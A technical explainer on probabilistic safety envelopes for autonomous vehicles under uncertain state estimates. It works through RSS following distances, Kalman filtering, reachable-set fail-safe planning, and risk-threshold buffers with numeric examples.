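# Probabilistic safety envelopes for autonomous vehicles when other road users' positions and speeds are only estimated

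## Safety envelopes, planners and estimated states

A safety envelope is the set of minimum distances that an autonomous vehicle must keep from other road users so that it can still avoid a crash if one of them brakes or swerves hard. Engineers usually compute it from the speeds involved, a reaction time, and limits on how hard each vehicle can brake. The calculation needs the positions and speeds of other road users, which a real vehicle can only estimate from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). If the estimates are off, the envelope can be too small. A probabilistic safety envelope adds distance until the chance that it is too small falls below a chosen limit.

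In 2017, Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules based on vehicle dynamics. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined those rules under real road conditions. They note that information about other vehicles will be imperfect, but that RSS assumes the distance to the car in front is known.

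### One cycle, from sensor to brake

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced RSS, divides a self-driving system into three stages: sense, plan and act. The ego vehicle (the autonomous vehicle whose actions are at issue) repeats these stages many times a second.

An autonomous vehicle's sensors produce camera images, radar echoes and lidar point clouds. Perception software turns these data into a list of objects, with one entry per road user. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) describe this list as the typical interface between perception and planning in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*. The software's tracker links detections of the same car across successive scans and estimates the car's position and velocity.

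The planner then chooses the ego vehicle's next action from the action set, which contains the options available at that moment. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish primitive actions (accelerate, decelerate, maintain speed), manoeuvres built from them (merge left), and longer sequences such as passing the vehicle ahead. Traffic rules and the physics of the car limit the action set, and a safety envelope limits it further.

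In many designs, a safety filter between the planner and the brakes enforces that limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes such a filter as a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and a mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. If the planner proposes to hold its speed behind a slower car and the gap is already at the envelope's edge, the filter commands braking instead. The survey's list of what a filter depends on starts with fresh state estimates that have justified bounds on their uncertainty. A filter can solve its equations perfectly and still let a dangerous command through if the lead car is not at its estimated position.

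Some commercial systems have a separate check of this general kind. For example, Waymo (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that monitors every trajectory its driving software proposes. Other companies are moving away from separate stages. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" neural networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network does not have to produce a list of positions and speeds, so a safety envelope for it would need those estimates from another source.

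### Margin, violation and collision

*Network-level Safety Metrics for Overall Traffic Safety Assessment* (2022) defines a minimum safe envelope by longitudinal distance (along the lane) and lateral distance (across it). Car-following involves only the longitudinal distance. The margin is the actual gap minus the gap the envelope requires. A negative margin is an envelope violation, which means the vehicle is closer than it should be but has not necessarily hit anything.

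Two cars show the difference. Both travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The envelope assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and that the rear car holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 5 m/s². Under those assumptions the front car stops in 25 m and the rear car in 60 m, so the rear car needs a gap of at least 35 m. (The RSS distance formula is a fuller version of this subtraction.) Suppose the actual gap is 30 m. The margin is −5 m and the envelope is violated. What follows depends on the front car:

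- If it drives on, nothing happens, and the rear car can ease off until the margin is positive again.
- If it brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 50 m, and the rear car comes to rest 20 m behind it.
- If it brakes at the full 8 m/s², the rear car has 55 m in which to stop and needs 60 m. It hits the front car at about 7 m/s.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their safety proof on the fact that two cars must be at an unsafe distance before they can collide. If a car responds properly from the moment the distance becomes unsafe, it will not hit the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than assumed. The probability of a crash should therefore normally be much lower than the probability of violating the safety envelope.

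Because of estimation errors, the envelope a vehicle computes from its estimates and enforces (the applied envelope) can differ from the one that would result if the real states of all road users were known (the true envelope). Suppose that, with the same two cars, the front car is moving at 18 m/s but the tracker estimates 20 m/s. The front car would then stop in about 20 m instead of 25 m, which makes the true envelope close to 40 m. A rear car that keeps a 37 m gap would compute a margin of 2 m when it is actually almost 3 m too close. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that limits the probability of this kind of error, where the true envelope is larger than the applied one.

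### What a state estimate contains

To limit that probability, the vehicle needs a measure of how wrong its estimates might be. According to Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, perception software may output either a probability distribution over the road user's possible states or a single best guess. With a single guess, engineers have to work out the likely error from other evidence, such as test results. Either way, the useful result is a mean (the best guess) and a measure of spread.

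The calculations from here on use one car-following example, with numbers invented for illustration. The ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s, which is known exactly. Its tracker estimates that the lead car is 62 m ahead and moving at 20 m/s in the same direction. These estimates have independent errors, with standard deviations of 1 m for the gap and 1 m/s for the lead car's speed.

The standard deviation measures the typical size of an error and is the square root of the average squared error around the mean. Its square is the variance. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. If the errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the 5% quantile is 1.64 standard deviations below the mean. This is 18.4 m/s for the lead car's speed and 60.4 m for the gap, so there is a one in twenty chance that the lead car is slower than 18.4 m/s. A differently shaped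 distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give a different quantile, so a tracker that reports only those two figures doesn't provide enough information to determine how likely large errors are.

The covariance of two errors is the average of their product. It is positive if the errors usually have the same sign and zero if they are independent. The sign matters because a shorter gap and a slower lead car both raise the risk of a collision. If the errors are independent, the chance that the speed and the gap both fall below their 5% quantiles is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. If the errors always moved together, it would be one in 20.

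None of these figures covers systematic error, such as a radar that always overestimates distance by half a metre. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, point out that averaging many measurements reduces random error but not systematic error. The usual formulation of the Kalman filter assumes there is no systematic error.

### How a tracker produces the estimate

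The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán devised in 1960. According to *Bayesian Approximation-Based Trajectory Prediction and Tracking with 4D Radar* (2025), lidar trackers typically pair it with a constant-velocity model, in which each road user keeps its present velocity until the next scan. At each scan, the filter predicts where the lead car should be, then blends that prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance.

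Suppose the filter predicts a gap of 59 m with a variance of 4 m² (a standard deviation of 2 m), and the sensor then measures 63 m with a variance of 4/3 m² (about 1.15 m). The weight on the measurement is the Kalman gain:

$$K = \frac{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{meas}}^2} = \frac{4}{4 + 4/3} = 0.75$$

The new estimate is 59 + 0.75 × (63 − 59) = 62 m. Its variance is (1 − 0.75) × 4 = 1 m², so its standard deviation is 1 m, smaller than that of either of the two estimates it combines. The filter uses only means and variances, so the errors need not be normally distributed, as Pei and colleagues stress.

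The sensor in this example measures only position, so the filter corrects the speed indirectly, through the covariance. A car that is farther ahead than predicted has probably been going faster too. Suppose the predicted speed was 19.25 m/s with a variance of 1.19 m²/s², and its covariance with the gap was 1 m²/s. Dividing that covariance by the gap's variance gives 0.25 m/s of speed correction for every metre of gap correction. The filter corrected the gap by 3 m, so it raises the speed by 0.75 m/s, to 20 m/s, and the speed's variance falls to 1 m²/s².

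That reproduces the car-following case, except that the update leaves a covariance of 0.25 m²/s between gap and speed, whereas the case sets it to zero. Because this covariance is positive, a gap shorter than estimated tends to go with a lead car slower than estimated. Assuming independence keeps the arithmetic simple but is slightly optimistic here.

### Why speed is often the weaker number

The update cut the variance of the gap by three quarters but the variance of the speed by only about a sixth. This is typical when a sensor measures position and the tracker has to infer speed. If a sensor measures position twice, 0.1 s apart, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.1 m, the difference between the measurements has a standard deviation of about 0.14 m. Dividing by 0.1 s gives a speed error of about 1.4 m/s, or 5 km/h. Waiting a second between measurements would reduce this to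 0.14 m/s, but only if the lead car held its speed for that second, and the most important case is when it has just started to brake.

Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues (2026) note in *AevaScenes* that conventional lidar yields speed only by comparing consecutive scans, and that a tracker needs several noisy positions before the result is usable. Collecting five scans takes half a second, in which a car at 60 mph travels about 13 m. Radar and a newer type of lidar instead measure speed using the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency of a wave reflected from a moving object. Narasimhan and colleagues, most of whom work for Aeva, the maker of this newer lidar, used it for their dataset. The tracker in *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026) feeds radar speeds into its Kalman filter as an extra observation, which refines the velocity estimate directly and steadies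 the position estimate over time.

Doppler sensors measure only the part of a car's motion along the line of sight. That suits car-following, where the lead car is straight ahead. A car crossing at right angles produces no Doppler shift, so its reading is the same as a parked car's.

In *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?*, Xie, Lisus and Barfoot (2026) estimated the speed of surrounding vehicles from single radar scans and compared the results with reference values derived from lidar. About 82% of the estimates were within 2 m/s. When a tracker combined successive scans, the mean velocity error over seven test drives ranged from 0.25 m/s to 1.64 m/s, depending on the setup. The lowest error came with perfect detections and a Doppler estimate to start each track, and the highest with a real detector and every new track starting at zero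 speed. A standard deviation of 1 m/s is therefore a fair order of magnitude. However, a normal distribution with that standard deviation would underestimate how often large single-scan errors occur, because it would put about 95% of errors within 2 m/s and the measured errors had heavy tails.

### Errors of state, of detection and of prediction

The probabilistic envelopes described so far are designed to handle small errors in the estimated position and speed of a road user that the vehicle has detected. Hoss and colleagues call this state uncertainty. They distinguish it from existence uncertainty, where the software misses a road user or reports one that is not there, and from classification uncertainty, where it might mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist.

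A missed road user isn't in the object list, so it has no mean or standard deviation, and widening the envelope around the listed objects doesn't account for it. Missed detections therefore limit any guarantee based on the object list, and they do occur at long range. Narasimhan and colleagues tested four detectors on moving pedestrians 200 to 400 m away, and all four scored 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 when given a single lidar scan without Doppler speeds.

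Even when a road user is located correctly, its next move is uncertain. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates this with recorded highway traffic. Cars normally stay in their lane, but occasionally one swerves into the next. A band around the predicted path wide enough to cover such rare events, about five standard deviations, extended into the neighbouring lanes and left other cars little room to drive alongside. Better sensors would not have narrowed the band much, because the uncertainty is about what the driver will do next.

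Envelopes mostly avoid this by assuming a bound on behaviour instead of predicting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a driver who allowed for the extreme worst case could not drive at all, so RSS sets a "reasonable" worst case, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. The car-following case likewise assumes that the lead car has been detected and that its braking is bounded. It also takes the ego vehicle's condition for granted, although Koopman and colleagues point out that hot brakes or worn tyres can lengthen a car's stopping distance without warning. The only quantities it treats as uncertain are the 62 m and the 20 m/s.

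## Envelopes built from vehicle dynamics alone

A dynamics-only envelope treats the 62 m gap and the lead car's speed of 20 m/s as exact, and calculates from braking physics how much room the ego vehicle needs. RSS does this with a short formula. Another approach computes every position that other road users could reach and ensures that the ego vehicle always has an escape route that avoids them all.

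### The RSS following distance

For a car that follows another, RSS considers one worst case. The lead car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking to expect from it. The ego vehicle needs a response time $\rho$ before its brakes act, and until then it may be accelerating at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ until it stops. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require a gap that is large enough for it to stop behind the lead car even so:

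$$d = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car (the ego vehicle) and $v_f$ that of the front car. The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero. For the car-following case, take $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a_{\text{acc}}$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 5 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s². The terms are then:

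- $v_r\rho$, the distance the ego vehicle covers at its present speed before it reacts: 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 m.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2$, the extra distance if it is accelerating during that time: 0.25 m.
- The third term, its braking distance from the 26 m/s it has reached by then: 676 / 10 = 67.6 m.
- The last term, the lead car's braking distance: 400 / 16 = 25 m. This counts in the ego vehicle's favour, because the lead car keeps moving while it brakes.

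The required gap is 55.35 m. The measured gap is 62 m, so the margin is 6.65 m.

The third term contributes more than half of the ego vehicle's stopping distance, so the result depends heavily on $b_{\min}$. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, interprets $b_{\min}$ as the hardest comfortable braking and quotes example values of 0.3 s, 2 m/s², 4 m/s² and 8 m/s² from the literature. With those values, the required gap is 64.5 m, so the same two cars are too close.

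The value of $b_{\max}$ must be assumed, because the ego vehicle cannot determine how hard the lead car can brake. The guarantee fails if the lead car brakes harder than assumed. Raising $b_{\max}$ makes that less likely but also makes the ego vehicle drive more cautiously. With no limit on the lead car's braking, the last term disappears and the required gap grows to 80.35 m, the same as for a stationary lead car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally with such gaps, and they want regulators to set the parameters.

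If two cars approach each other in the same lane, nothing counts in the ego vehicle's favour. The required gap is the sum of the two stopping distances. For two cars at 15 m/s with the parameters above, that is 66.7 m. (RSS also lets the car that is on the correct side brake more gently than the other one, which would lengthen this somewhat.)

### Lateral distance, and when a situation is dangerous

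For cars next to each other, the worst case is that both accelerate sideways towards each other at $a_{\text{lat}}$ during the response time, and then brake sideways at $b_{\text{lat}}$ until neither has any sideways speed left. Let $w$ be the speed at which a car is already moving sideways towards the other one (negative if it is moving away). The ground it covers sideways before it stops is then

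$$s(w) = w\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{lat}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(w + \rho\, a_{\text{lat}})^2}{2\,b_{\text{lat}}}$$

The required lateral distance is the sum for the two cars, whose speeds towards each other are $w_1$ and $w_2$, plus a constant:

$$d_{\text{lat}} = \mu + \left[\, s(w_1) + s(w_2) \,\right]_+$$

The constant $\mu$ is a small allowance for every car's wandering within its lane. If $\rho$ is again 0.5 s, both lateral limits are 1 m/s² and $\mu$ is 0.1 m, two cars driving straight ahead need 0.6 m between them. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need about 1.2 m.

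Cars often breach one of the two distances in normal driving. A car following another in the same lane has no lateral gap to it, and two cars side by side on a motorway have no longitudinal gap. Since a crash requires the cars to be close in both directions, a situation is dangerous under RSS only when both distances are too small. The distance breached second determines the required response. If a car in the next lane drifts over, the lateral distance is breached second, so the response is to stop moving sideways. If a car in the same lane comes too close, the longitudinal distance is breached second, so the response is to brake.

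### The proper response

In the car-following case, the gap shrinks by 5 m every second while both cars hold their speed, and it reaches 55.35 m after 1.33 s. From then on the proper response applies. For the first half second, the ego vehicle may do anything except accelerate harder than 2 m/s². After that, it must brake at 5 m/s² or harder until the distance is safe again. If the lead car continues at 20 m/s, about a tenth of a second of braking is enough, because each 1 m/s that the ego vehicle loses cuts the required gap by more than 5 m. If the lead car brakes hard, the ego vehicle may have to brake to a standstill, and it must not set off again while the gap is too small. The lead car must brake no harder than $b_{\max}$.

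The ego vehicle calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that these limits never contradict each other on a road where all lanes run the same way. For example, the rules don't require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because it might need to brake for the car in front at the same moment.

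A further rule covers drivers who do not respond as required. If a car keeps cutting in when it should have stopped moving sideways, the ego vehicle must brake or swerve to avoid it, provided it can do so without causing another crash.

### What RSS proves

The proof that the ego vehicle won't hit the car in front starts from a safe gap and moves forward step by step in time. If the gap stays safe, there is no crash. If it becomes unsafe, the proper response keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the ego vehicle has stopped, and the same argument applies from then on. As Hasuo puts it, RSS reduces a question about future safety to a condition that the vehicle can check now.

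On a road with several lanes, the corresponding theorem is that no two cars collide if all cars give the proper response at all times. The ego vehicle cannot ensure this alone, because when other cars surround it on a motorway, it cannot stop one of them from driving into it. RSS therefore offers a manufacturer a vehicle that does not cause crashes, and Hasuo notes that this also helps to settle who is liable when a crash happens.

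In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) rebuilt the longitudinal part of the proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with physical motion. Their proof requires that the two cars start at a safe distance and that $b_{\min}$ be smaller than $b_{\max}$, meaning the ego vehicle plans to brake more gently than the lead car might.

That second condition matters because the RSS formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the lead car brakes harder, then once the ego vehicle is the faster of the two, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, so checking those two moments is enough. Hasuo goes through the four possible patterns of speeds and calls the condition crucial.

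### Cars that would overlap while braking

If the ego vehicle has the better brakes, the gap can be smallest before the cars stop. Koopman and colleagues found this case while modelling the formula. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at only 5 m/s², with the other parameters unchanged, the ego vehicle needs 55 m to stop and the lead car 62.5 m. The formula gives a negative number, so the required gap is zero. But the ego vehicle speeds up for half a second while the lead car is already slowing down, so it is temporarily the faster car. If they started bumper to bumper, their calculated positions would overlap by up to 2.9 m before the ego vehicle fell back and stopped behind the lead car.

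The correction adds up how much of the gap the ego vehicle uses before the two speeds are equal. During the response time it closes in by the first two terms below. By the end of that time it is faster by $u = (v_r - v_f) + (a_{\text{acc}} + b_{\max})\rho$, and it loses this extra speed at the rate $b_{\min} - b_{\max}$:

$$d_{\text{overlap}} = (v_r - v_f)\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{\text{acc}} + b_{\max})\,\rho^2 + \frac{u^2}{2\,(b_{\min} - b_{\max})}$$

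The required gap is the larger of the corrected distance and the original RSS distance. The correction applies only if the ego vehicle brakes harder than the lead car and is faster at the end of the response time. It doesn't apply in the car-following case, so the required gap remains 55.35 m.

Koopman and colleagues then used the corrected distance to show how much depends on the two braking limits. They set both cars to 25 m/s, the response time to 0.5 s and the ego vehicle's acceleration to 0.3 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s²). They divided the possible braking limits into ranges and computed the gap for the worst combination in each. A selection of their results, in metres:

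| Lead car's hardest braking | Ego vehicle brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | 0.3–0.4 g | 0.6–1.0 g | Above 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| Above 1 g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

The left-hand column is for an ego vehicle on ice. The 727 m in the bottom row is the distance it needs if the lead car stops instantly, since the top range has no upper limit. The 1.4 m at the other extreme comes from the overlap correction; the original formula would give zero.

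No single row or column suits all driving. A 700 m following distance would be safe on ice but impractical on a dry road. Braking also depends on things that change within seconds, such as a slope, a patch of snow under one wheel, or a bend that uses up some of the tyres' grip. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, each with its own limits and proof, and having the vehicle switch between them as conditions change. The uncertainty is then whether the vehicle has picked the right region. They prefer this to putting probability distributions into the formula, because they think that could make RSS much less valuable as a proof.

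### Reachable sets and fail-safe plans

The RSS distances work best on lanes that run the same way. At a junction, or with a pedestrian at the kerb, there is no obvious front and rear car, and RSS needs further rules about routes and priority. Reachable sets handle such scenes more directly. A road user's reachable set contains every state it could get to by a certain time, given where it is now and how hard it can accelerate, brake and turn. Its predicted occupancy is the ground it could cover in those states. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, call a plan safe if the space the ego vehicle will occupy never intersects the predicted occupancy of other road users. They demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

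These sets grow quickly. After a few seconds a car could be almost anywhere on the road ahead, and a planner that had to avoid the whole set for its entire journey would soon have nowhere to go. The solution is to require only that the ego vehicle can always escape. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a cycle that works as follows:

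1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory, usually on the basis of what other road users will most likely do.
2. A prediction tool computes the occupancy of every other road user for all movements that are physically possible and that traffic rules allow.
3. The software finds the last moment on the intended trajectory from which the ego vehicle can still escape, the "time-to-react".
4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the predicted occupancies and ends in a state that can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
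5. If it finds one, the ego vehicle may follow the intended trajectory for now. If it doesn't, the ego vehicle carries on with the last plan that passed, including that plan's fail-safe ending.

In the car-following case, if the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m, with its rear bumper 87 m ahead of the ego vehicle's present position. Any other legal behaviour leaves it farther away. The ego vehicle needs 62.5 m to stop from 25 m/s at 5 m/s², so it can hold its speed for another 24.5 m, or just under one second, before it has to brake (ignoring any delay in the brakes). If the lead car is still driving normally when the next cycle begins, its reachable set has moved forward and the ego vehicle gains more time.

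The guarantee follows by the same kind of induction as in RSS. The vehicle begins at a standstill, which is safe, and in each later cycle it either has a new verified plan or still has the old one.

For a following car, the two approaches give similar distances. Pek and Althoff use nearly the same formula as RSS, including a separate case for cars that would overlap while braking, but without the allowance for acceleration during the response time. With the parameters used here, their formula gives 50 m and RSS gives 55.35 m. Their method can also include swerving. With the settings from their test vehicle (0.3 s to react, 3.5 m to the next lane and up to 8 m/s² of lateral acceleration), the ego vehicle could be as close as about 12 m behind the lead car and still swerve clear if the next lane is free.

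Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on other drivers to follow common-sense rules, which they may not do, and for lacking a formal specification against which software could check a trajectory. Strauss and Mitsch have since supplied a formal version of the longitudinal rules. The first criticism also applies to reachable sets, which normally contain only legal movements, although the prediction tool can widen the set for a road user who is misbehaving. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls the guarantee from its version of the method "legal safety", meaning that the ego vehicle never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. The ego vehicle can still be in an accident if another driver breaks those rules.

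### Tests of fail-safe planning

Pek and colleagues tested their method on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The ego vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that had no information about other road users.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and placed a foam car in the BMW's lane. The BMW drove towards the foam car at about 10 m/s, then switched to the fail-safe trajectory and stopped. In other experiments, it swerved around a simulated car that cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian. The BMW stayed safe in all 127 experiments. However, the dangerous movements were simulated, so the software had more information about them than sensors would have provided.

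Pek and Althoff also recorded four drives by a human on a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich, then checked the driver's inputs to find out how often the method would intervene in ordinary traffic. In the drive with the most interventions, the software made 6,157 checks and found a fail-safe trajectory in 98.36% of them. Pek and Althoff judged 47 of the 101 failures to be justified. The driver was too close to the car in front in 26 of these, and high uncertainty in the vehicle's perception of its surroundings caused 18. Most of the 54 unjustified failures occurred because the software lacked information about who had right of way. The longest of those lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by 30%.

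*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports a later, narrower test on a real vehicle. A Volkswagen van called EDGAR ran a planner that ignored a stop line, and the repair software made the van stop at the line for about five seconds. The test shows that such software can correct a plan on a real vehicle, but it provides little evidence about crashes with other road users.

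### Uses and extensions in 2025 and 2026

*ScenePilot* (2026) uses RSS to generate difficult test scenes for self-driving software. It describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, which is good for driving but unhelpful for finding hard cases that a vehicle could still survive. It therefore computes a second distance for cars that react instantly and brake as hard as physics allows. If both cars in the running example could brake at 8 m/s², that distance would be about 14 m. Between 14 m and 55 m, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous although a perfect driver could still avoid a crash.

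Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, apply RSS to a car that sends its planning to a nearby server over a mobile network. This saves computing power in the car but lengthens the response time. They measured that time by placing a dummy object in front of a simulated car 500 times and used the 99th percentile, which was 0.319 s for planning in the car and 0.450 s for planning on the server. Switching planning back to the car takes another 0.054 s.

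Dehler and colleagues add a third state, "guarded", between safe and dangerous. With the speeds and braking limits of the running example, a gap of more than 53.5 m would be safe even with the slower server. Between 50.7 m and 53.5 m, the state would be guarded and the car would get its own planner ready. Below 50.7 m, it would switch back and give the proper response. They tested this on eight drives in real traffic in Ulm, using a second vehicle to provoke close situations and longer response times to make them occur more easily. Seven times the car passed through the guarded state and back to safe without having to switch. Six times the car had time in the guarded state to prepare for danger, and four times the situation went straight from safe to dangerous.

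Researchers now use reachable sets to check planners that nobody can verify directly. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), the large language model GPT-4o ranks possible actions such as "decelerate, follow lane", and the software executes the first one for which the ego vehicle's reachable set stays clear of the other vehicles. In simulated dense traffic on a four-lane highway, the system completed 73.3% of 30 runs without a collision when it considered only the most likely behavior of other cars, and 100% when it considered everything they could do. An earlier language-model driver without such a check completed 53.3%.

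The full sets restricted the ego vehicle only slightly in these runs. It had to use a fail-safe action in 7.4% of time steps and travelled 88.6 m on average. When Lin and colleagues also made it satisfy formal traffic rules, including a safe following distance, fail-safe actions rose to 26.9% of steps and the average distance fell to 70.1 m. Most runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the car in front, so it first had to brake.

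The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same principle where parked cars or buildings block the view. It commits to an optimistic plan only if it has a fallback that avoids other road users whatever they do within the traffic rules. Otherwise, it follows the fallback it found one step earlier.

### Where the measured state counts as exact

RSS takes the gap and the two speeds as single numbers, so any error in them carries over into the required gap. In the car-following case, if the lead car is really moving at 17 m/s, the required gap rises to 62.3 m, which uses up the whole 6.65 m margin. The proof still holds for the real speed, but the software has applied it to the estimated speed.

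The formal and extended versions also leave errors in estimated positions and speeds out of the distance formula. Strauss and Mitsch derive a monitor that checks during driving whether their proof still applies, but it uses measured values for every variable. Dehler and colleagues account for variation in response times but still use one value for each tracked position and speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing errors in a separate part of their paper, not in the distance formula.

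Reachable sets are more flexible here, because the computation can start from a set of possible states instead of a single one. Althoff and Dolan include sensor noise and partly unknown initial states, and Pek, Koschi and Althoff say their framework in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* handles uncertain measurements. But each method still assumes that perception is reliable in some respect. Pek and Althoff assume that the vehicle detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. Lin and colleagues take the predicted occupancies as given, and the guarantee in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* holds only if the reachable sets are exact or too large.

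The size of the starting set also has to be chosen. If the ego vehicle allows for errors of up to 1 m in the gap and 1 m/s in the lead car's speed, the worst case is a gap of 61 m with a required distance of 57.8 m, which is still safe. If it allows for 2 m and 2 m/s, the worst case is a gap of 60 m with a required distance of 60.1 m, so it has to brake. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so any bounded set will sometimes miss the true state. With the standard deviation of 1 m/s assumed here, the lead car's true speed would fall outside the 2 m/s allowance about one time in twenty.

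## Defining an envelope by its maximum probability of violation

With a probabilistic envelope, engineers choose how often the allowance for estimation errors may be too small. They set a risk threshold β, the largest probability of an envelope violation they will accept, and the software adds enough distance to keep the probability at or below β.

### The 2022 definition

Bernhard and colleagues limit the probability that the true envelope, computed from the real states, is larger than the applied one:

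$$P(\text{true envelope larger than applied envelope}) \le \beta$$

The probability of violation is the total probability of all the possible states for which the true envelope would be larger than the applied one, whether by a centimetre or by 20 m. β therefore limits how often the applied envelope is too small, but not the size of the shortfall.

In car-following, the envelope extends back from the lead car's rear bumper, so an error in that car's estimated position shifts the edge of the envelope, and an error in its estimated speed changes the envelope's length.

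An applied envelope that is too small doesn't always lead to a violation, because the ego vehicle may keep more distance than that envelope requires. If the vehicle drives exactly at the edge of the applied envelope, it violates the true envelope with a probability of at most β, and the probability is lower if it stays farther back.

RSS still gives the required distance for any particular state, and β determines how many of the possible states the applied envelope must cover. The vehicle can still check its distance at any moment because it needs only the current estimates and their error distribution.

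Bernhard and colleagues were also responding to the difficulty of assessing a whole system when perception and planning have separate safety specifications. A perception team might report that its speed errors have a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and a planning team might prove that its rules prevent collisions when the speeds are exact. Neither result gives the probability that the car is too close to another road user, which depends on both perception and planning. In *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bernhard (2022) suggests that the same kind of envelope could also cover errors in carrying out a plan, such as control delays.

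Bernhard and colleagues find the applied envelope by iterative worst-case analysis, and they tested it in a simulated motorway merge. In the simplest car-following case, a short formula is enough to find the envelope.

### The margin as a random quantity

The ego vehicle's speed is exact in the running example, so the required gap $d$ varies only with the lead car's speed $v_f$. That speed appears only in the last term of the RSS formula, $-v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$. Its slope at the estimated speed is

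$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial v_f} = -\frac{v_f}{b_{\max}} = -\frac{20}{8} = -2.5 \text{ m per m/s}$$

If the lead car is 1 m/s slower than estimated, the required gap is about 2.5 m longer. Let $e_g$ and $e_v$ be the errors in the gap and the speed (the true value minus the estimate). The estimated margin is 6.65 m, so the true margin is approximately

$$m \approx 6.65 + e_g + 2.5\,e_v$$

The variances of independent errors add up, once each error has been converted into metres of margin:

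$$\sigma_m = \sqrt{1^2 + (2.5 \times 1)^2} = \sqrt{7.25} \approx 2.69 \text{ m}$$

If both errors are normally distributed, so is the margin. The estimated margin of 6.65 m is 2.47 standard deviations above zero, so there is about a 0.7% probability that the ego vehicle is already violating the true envelope.

To turn this into an envelope, let $z_\beta$ be the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of β in the lower tail. The ego vehicle must keep a measured gap of at least

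$$d_\beta = d(\hat v_f) + z_\beta\,\sigma_m$$

where $\hat v_f$ is the estimated speed of the lead car. The extra distance $z_\beta\sigma_m$ is the buffer. For the running example, with β applying to a single instant:

| β | $z_\beta$ | Buffer | Required gap | Room left at 62 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 m | 55.35 m | 6.65 m |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 4.4 m | 59.8 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 6.3 m | 61.6 m | 0.4 m |
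| 0.001 | 3.09 | 8.3 m | 63.7 m | −1.7 m |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 12.8 m | 68.1 m | −6.1 m |

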